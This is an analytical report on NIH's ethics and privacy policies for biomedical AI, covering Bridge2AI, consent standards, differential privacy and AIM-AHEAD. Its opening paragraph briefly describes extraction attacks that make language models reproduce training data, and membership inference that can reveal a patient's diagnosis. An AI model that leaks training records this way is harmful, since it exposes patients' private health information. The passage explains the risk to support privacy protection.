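A model can leak its training data even when the data are kept in a secure system. Researchers have prompted GPT-2 and GPT-4 to reproduce passages from their training data. In a subtler attack, called membership inference, someone tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If everyone in that set had the same disease, a positive result reveals the person's diagnosis.

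NIH responded by restricting generative AI models trained on human genomic data that researchers need its approval to access. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), issued on March 28, classifies these models and their parameters, the numbers set during training, as derivatives of the data. Researchers with access to the data may still build such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share the models only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep them after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks the rules.

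Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for technical ways to prevent leaks. One candidate is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible resulting models. The procedure satisfies the standard if, for every such pair and every S,

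Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a patient's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely than leaving it out, so an attacker learns little about whether that patient took part. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which can make the model less accurate. Accuracy may fall most for patients with rare conditions, because few others in the data resemble them.

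The pause was a sensible precaution, since nobody can recall a model once copies have spread, but it is crude because it treats models that leak no training data the same as models that reproduce it. It also makes research harder to verify, because other scientists can't easily check a model that its makers have to delete. AMIA (2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access systems. Comments on the pause closed in July 2025, but NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance or lifted the restriction.

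### The missing consent standard

NIH does not appear to have published the consent standards that recommendation 4 called for. The closest document is NIH's *Informed Consent for Secondary Research with Data and Biospecimens* (2022), which offers sample wording for consent forms and is "completely voluntary". According to NIH's *Considerations for Obtaining Informed Consent*, it addresses only data and samples collected during a primary research study. It therefore does not cover scraped material or ordinary hospital records. NIH's AI guidance illustrates how existing policies apply to AI, according to NIH's *Use of AI*.

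In December 2025, NIH proposed a policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including genomic, proteomic and personal health data (NIH, 2025). Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to it and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. Registration alone would not count as controlled access. AI-READI and CM4AI might therefore have to tighten their rules for new data, though data already shared would need only a risk assessment.

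The proposal would also strengthen consent requirements for genomic data covered by NIH's sharing policy. Researchers could not share data from samples collected after 2015 without consent, which NIH expects to be opt-in. Removing Frances's name would no longer be enough to share her DNA data without her consent, but the rule would not cover all her other records. The listed revisions to the genomic policy do not address the pause on generative models.

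The comment period ended on March 18, 2026, and NIH has released the responses as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final policy. In October, NIH (2026) announced that it was working with the Department of Energy and the research organization Biohub to use existing biomedical data for AI models that predict how cells and biological systems respond to disease. If those data include samples from older studies, some donors may be in Frances's position.

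## Building ethics in from the start

The working group wanted NIH to deal with ethics before paying researchers to collect the next generation of data, because nobody can rewrite a consent form that a volunteer has already signed.

In their December 2019 slides, Glazer and Tabak said the time to invest in ethics was now, "before we dig a deeper hole". Under recommendation 1, on flagship datasets, they asked for processes that would "strengthen ethical criteria for dataset use", including consent, privacy and accountability. They also advised NIH to "include social scientists and humanists from the beginning of projects", which could help teams find biased data before a system spread widely.

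Recommendation 5 called for a group of experts and community representatives to draft ethical principles, test them and find ways to enforce them. The principles were to cover the problems that machine learning raises in biomedicine beyond those it raises in other fields.

### The case for acting early

The co-chairs did not set out a full argument, but their advice seems to rest on three premises:

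- NIH was about to pay for new data.
- Decisions about whom to include, what to record and what consent to seek are costly to reverse.
- By the time anyone finds harm in a system that hospitals already use, patients have suffered it.

In 2021, NIH planned to spend about $96 million on flagship datasets. But of the four Bridge2AI projects, one gathers existing hospital records and another studies cell lines collected decades ago. Ethicists who joined those projects could still influence how the teams used this material, but they were too late to change how it was obtained.

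Some decisions are hard to reverse. Suppose a team records 3,000 voices to look for signs of disease and forgets to ask each speaker's first language, which would have taken seconds at sign-up. Two years later, the team has to contact everyone again. If a third don't reply, the team can't tell whether its model misclassifies accents as signs of disease in those 1,000 people.

Other decisions are easier to change. In the Obermeyer study, a new label removed most of the cost algorithm's bias without any new data. A team can also relax tight access rules later. The voice project, for example, began to offer controlled access to its raw recordings in September 2025, according to Bridge2AI's *Press Releases & Announcements*. But if a team starts with open downloads, it can't recall the copies.

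A recent case supports the premise about harm. In January 2026, members of the Council of Councils, an NIH advisory panel, discussed an article reporting that unqualified researchers had used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study for work meant to advance eugenicist ideas. According to NIH's minutes, officials replied that the data were de-identified, that the agency had dealt with the incident several years earlier, and that access now required several layers of review. The added review protects future data but can't undo that use. At the same meeting, the director of another NIH study of children suggested that preventing misuse was more useful than detecting it.

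Later checks are still necessary. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health, and an ethicist who had reviewed only how the insurance claims were collected would probably have missed it. NIH would be making a mistake if it cut audits to fund early ethics work.

### Uses that nobody planned

Critics can object that nobody knows at the start what researchers will do with a dataset. An ethicist indeed cannot list every future use, especially for Bridge2AI, because NIH asked for "hypothesis-agnostic" data, meaning data that a team collects without one research question in mind.

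But a team can prepare for misuse without a complete list. The planners of the ABCD study could not have known who would misuse its data, but they could have guessed that someone might use data on children's brains to make claims about race. All of Us, NIH's large national health study, has a formal policy against stigmatizing research and a board, which includes participants, to review questionable proposals. This arrangement requires much less foresight because people can judge each use when it comes up. The team still has to decide early who will judge, because volunteers deserve to know that before they consent.

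### The group's own order of work

The working group did not fully follow its own advice. It asked NIH to support new datasets but left the consent standards and ethical principles to groups that did not yet exist. In its slides, the working group did not ask the data projects to wait for either document.

The slides list five things that a flagship project should do:

- address key biomedical challenges with machine learning;
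- advance machine learning methods for later use in biomedicine;
- produce transformative datasets;
- find new ways to gather massive data;
- involve leading machine learning researchers.

None of the five is about ethics. The only instruction for reviewing proposals is to include experts in machine learning as well as in the traditional biomedical fields. The call for stronger ethical criteria is on the same slide, but a panel without an ethicist would have had trouble judging whether a proposal met those criteria.

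This order is defensible, because writing principles can take years and people who draft them without a real project tend to produce generalities. The rules could be worked out in the flagship projects. But adding ethics to the expertise required of reviewers would not have delayed anything.

### From AIBLE to Bridge2AI

NIH's first plan for the flagship datasets, the May 2020 concept for Artificial Intelligence for BiomedicaL Excellence (AIBLE), improved the order of work by proposing to develop "ethically and analytically sound design principles" and build tools for handling data before generating any. NIH planned five initiatives with staggered starts. Data design centers were listed first, followed by tools and testbeds, and large-scale "gold data generation" was fourth. The last would evaluate and improve existing public datasets.

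AIBLE was less detailed on the content of ethics, and none of its five initiatives was devoted to the subject. The design centers were to turn the attributes of "ML-friendliness" into standards, but the working group's examples of those attributes had left out representation.

NIH gave ethics a budget line in its call for Bridge2AI proposals, released on May 13, 2021. It required every data project to include six modules, each with its own experts. The agency listed the modules in the order it expected the work to happen, with ethics second and data acquisition fifth.

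| Module | Main task | Connection with ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming | Set up governance and get different disciplines to work together | Recruits people from varied backgrounds and helps to gather community views |
| Ethical and Trustworthy AI/ML | Study and help to resolve the ethical problems of the project | The whole module |
| Standards | Make data from different sources compatible | Applies the ethics module's principles to inclusion and to whether the data are sufficient |
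| Tool Development and Optimization | Build software and hardware for preparing and analyzing data | May include tools for handling bias in data and algorithms |
| Data Acquisition | Generate the new datasets | Works with the ethics team on the design and collection of data |
| Skills and Workforce Development | Train researchers | Helps to create and share datasheets and model cards |

NIH planned to spend $96 million over four years on five to eight awards, and the program ended up with four data projects. A separate center with its own ethics staff would connect them. NIH also reserved the right to fund modules separately, so an ethics team from one proposal could work on another team's data.

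### What the ethics module required

NIH wanted "a culture of ethical inquiry (rather than compliance)". Each project's ethics team had to do its own research on the problems raised by the project's scientific goals, and the proposal had to explain how the findings would affect planning, data collection and evaluation. This is more demanding than the usual ethics review, in which a committee approves a protocol that others have written.

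NIH suggested that a team might study open-ended consent for AI research in different communities, examine the privacy risks of combining genomes with retinal scans and social data, or check that the project would not worsen inequities in later medical decisions. NIH wanted teams that combined technical people with specialists in fields such as bioethics, law, health disparities, sociology and the humanities, much as the working group had advised. Applicants also had to submit a plan for including people from under-represented groups and institutions.

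Under the module's description, the ethics team was to identify problems, assess them and "help address" them, but it had no power to stop a release. The description did not specify who would prevail if the scientists disagreed with the team. The program's later criteria partly fill that gap by requiring a governance chair.

### Choosing cells

The best account of an ethics team at work comes from Cell Maps for AI (CM4AI), a project that maps the structure of human cells. Between June and November 2024, Pacia, Stevens and colleagues interviewed 18 people connected with the project for *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Functional Genomics Data Generation*. The 18 included investigators, researchers and NIH participants, and made up about 85% of everyone the team wanted to reach. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the early stages of an AI project, from choosing the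 problem to generating and evaluating the data. Three researchers then coded the transcripts by theme.

Interviewees found some decisions fairly easy, such as prioritizing transparency and models with explainable results. Choosing the cell lines was harder. The project needed cells that behave reliably in the laboratory, but it also had to consider whether donors had given informed consent and whether the cells represented a diverse population. These aims can conflict because the most dependable line may be an old, widely used one with the weakest evidence of consent, and laboratories may be much less familiar with a new line from a consenting donor. According to the study, people from several disciplines worked together to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of particular lines.

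That is what the working group had hoped for, though the evidence is limited. The interviews show that people discussed ethics and found the discussion useful, but it would take a comparison with a similar project without ethicists to show whether their involvement changed which cells the project chose. Pacia and colleagues call for research on how this kind of teamwork influences ethical deliberation.

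The study also illustrates the worry that embedded ethicists may go easy on colleagues because they see them every week and depend on the project for their salaries. Bridge2AI paid for the research, and one of the study's seven authors, Timothy Clark, was also the first author of a paper presenting CM4AI's data. Interviewees may have been reluctant to complain, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

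Outsiders keep their independence, but they usually arrive after the important decisions and see only what the project publishes. Insiders can also be blunt, as Clayton and colleagues were about the power of sponsors and investigators. A sensible arrangement would combine an embedded team for daily decisions with occasional reviews by people the project doesn't choose or pay.

### Principles without an enforcer

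Written principles are easy to ignore when breaking them carries no penalty, and the working group had not proposed any penalties. Supporters can reply that principles give reviewers and journals a standard to apply, and that funders can make them binding. The Bridge2AI call is good evidence for this reply, because applicants had to include an ethics module to compete for funding. That requirement probably did more than a page of principles would have.

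But that power covered only one program, and NIH's wider work on principles moved slowly. Between December 2021 and March 2022, NIH held three short online workshops and a five-day "innovation lab" on ethical AI. Participants, including artists interested in the social effects of technology, were meant to form new collaborations and find creative ways to solve ethical dilemmas. The first workshop came nearly four months after the deadline for Bridge2AI proposals.

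NIH created an agency-wide AI Ethics Working Group, which convened the 2024 workshop on transparency with the Office of Data Science Strategy. The workshop's title described only a move "toward" an ethical framework. That June, Tabak and Gregurick (2024), in *Creation of AI Working Group*, showed the ACD all eight recommendations from 2019 and a summary of progress on Bridge2AI. The ethics entry was a paper under review, and they mentioned no published principles.

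Researchers have tried to fill the gap. In *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools* (2023), they set out to write principles for advancing health equity and the diversity of researchers in machine learning. But NIH's grantees do not have to follow principles published in a journal unless the agency adopts them.

### How "trustworthy" came in

The word "trustworthy" does not appear on the working group's December 2019 slides or in the AIBLE concept, though it was already in use around NIH. Cutillo, Sharma and colleagues (2020) discussed trustworthiness in *Machine intelligence in healthcare*, after an NIH workshop in July 2019. In December 2020, a White House executive order promoted "trustworthy" AI across the federal government, and five months later the word was in the title of Bridge2AI's ethics module. The order may have encouraged the change.

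In the 2021 call, the term covered accuracy, reliability, bias, transparency, accountability, consent, privacy and the involvement of the people affected. GovCIO Media's *NIH Tackles Equitable AI for Biomedical, Behavioral Science* described NIH's aim as building trustworthy algorithms "from the get-go", and mentioned privacy, bias and access.

By January 2026 the meaning of trustworthiness had narrowed. According to NIH's minutes, Stephen Sherry, acting director of the National Library of Medicine, told the Council of Councils that trustworthiness is measurable and means how well an AI system works for different people and in different circumstances. This definition is useful because researchers can test AI systems against it, and it covers models that fail for a particular group. But a model could pass every such test even if its developers had trained it on records that patients never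 agreed to share.

### Bridge2AI's second stage

Bridge2AI has produced the datasets it promised, though some came late in the program. CM4AI published a new test version of its data in November 2025, and the diabetes project released the third edition of its dataset in December. In January 2026, NIH expected the critical care records later that month.

NIH proposed a second stage at the January meeting, and the council approved the concept. NIH requested $90 million over five years, or $18 million a year, including the cost of sustaining the first stage. The 2021 plan had allowed about $24 million a year for the data projects alone.

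The new money is mainly for using data. An "Innovation Funnel" will give modest funding and expert advice to people with ideas for using the four datasets. The best ideas will then get more support, including a risk assessment. A research network will work on methods for designing and evaluating medical AI, and its coordinating committee will share ethical and technical frameworks.

Bruce Tromberg, who directs NIH's imaging institute, said ethics had been part of all the program's activities. According to the minutes, however, neither of the two initiatives in the second stage is devoted to ethics. When a council member asked about involving the public, Tromberg pointed to an earlier partnership with disabled people on COVID-19 tests and said NIH could design similar partnerships. By the working group's standard, NIH should have included such partners when it designed the program.

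Tromberg also said that AI-ready datasets, almost nonexistent in 2020, were now common. Eight months earlier, a review for the same council had listed a lack of comprehensive, high-quality AI-ready data as an obstacle to medical AI. Both may be true if many datasets are technically ready but few cover the population well, in which case NIH still has early decisions to get right.

### AIM-AHEAD

NIH's other large program from this period, AIM-AHEAD, tries to change who builds medical AI. NIH launched the program, a consortium "to Advance Health Equity and Researcher Diversity", in July 2021. By June 2024 it had made more than 274 awards, for purposes including training researchers, addressing bias in data and working with underserved communities.

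NIH's May 2025 review of the AIM-AHEAD program, *AIM-AHEAD Council of Councils Working Group*, was favorable. The program had trained 387 investigators and supported projects with tribes, community health centers and hospitals that treat many patients who cannot pay. Its online platform had more than 7,000 members. These results describe participation and do not show that the resulting models are fairer.

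The reviewers' main complaint was that the awards were too short. They lasted one year, and preparation took about four months, which left eight for training. In that time, trainees had to obtain data agreements and ethics decisions, often at institutions where few staff knew the process. The reviewers wanted awards of two or three years. Their point applies to any effort to build ethics in from the start, since people who are short of time tend to treat ethical review as paperwork.

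The program's stated purpose has changed. In 2024, Tabak and Gregurick said it aimed to increase participation by researchers and communities "currently underrepresented in the development of AI". The 2025 review and NIH's AI page, last reviewed in April 2026, refer instead to researchers and communities "across the US". A program open to everyone can still reach neglected hospitals, but it is harder to hold NIH to a goal that doesn't mention them.

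The change fits the agency's new priorities. In *Advancing NIH's Mission Through a Unified Strategy*, a statement that the agency updated in July 2026, NIH director Bhattacharya (2025) says that past research on health disparities brought no tangible improvement for the populations it was meant to help. NIH will now favor tested solutions over further measurement. The statement also allows distinctions by race only where they are directly relevant to the health outcome under study, but with algorithms, researchers often have to check to find out whether race matters. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and White patients because the hospital had recorded race, even though the algorithm did not use it. In late 2026, Bridge2AI's website carried a notice that it was under review for changes to comply with "Administration directives".

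### A second working group and a new strategy

In June 2024, Tabak and Gregurick presented the charge of a second ACD working group on AI, which gave ethics a larger place than the 2018 charge had. The group was to assess progress, set research priorities, define the related privacy, security, ethical, policy and cost problems, and recommend ways to spread the benefits fairly. Bhattacharya does not mention this group in his account of NIH's AI priorities.

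NIH has since prepared its first AI strategic plan. According to Fierce Healthcare's *NIH seeks comment on creation of first AI strategic plan*, Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, asked for comments on AI in biomedical discovery, public health and clinical decisions. Bhattacharya said in an earlier version of his statement that NIH would develop the plan, and in the July 2026 version he says it has. NIH does not appear to have published the plan.

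The plan's stated aims are to make AI models more transparent, set standards for replicating research that uses AI, and bring discoveries to patients faster. It will also address how to validate AI in health care. The working group was also concerned about transparency and validation, but the summary does not mention consent, bias or ethical principles, though the full plan may cover them. When NIH (2025) introduced its data science strategy for 2025 to 2030, Gregurick did promise "responsible innovation".

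NIH's newest large effort is the Bio Genesis Mission, part of a national program to speed up science with AI. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* is dated July 22, 2026. In October, NIH described the aim as "SI-ready" data for models of human biology. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Because the mission will reuse older data, its staff will inherit many earlier decisions about whom to include and what to record.
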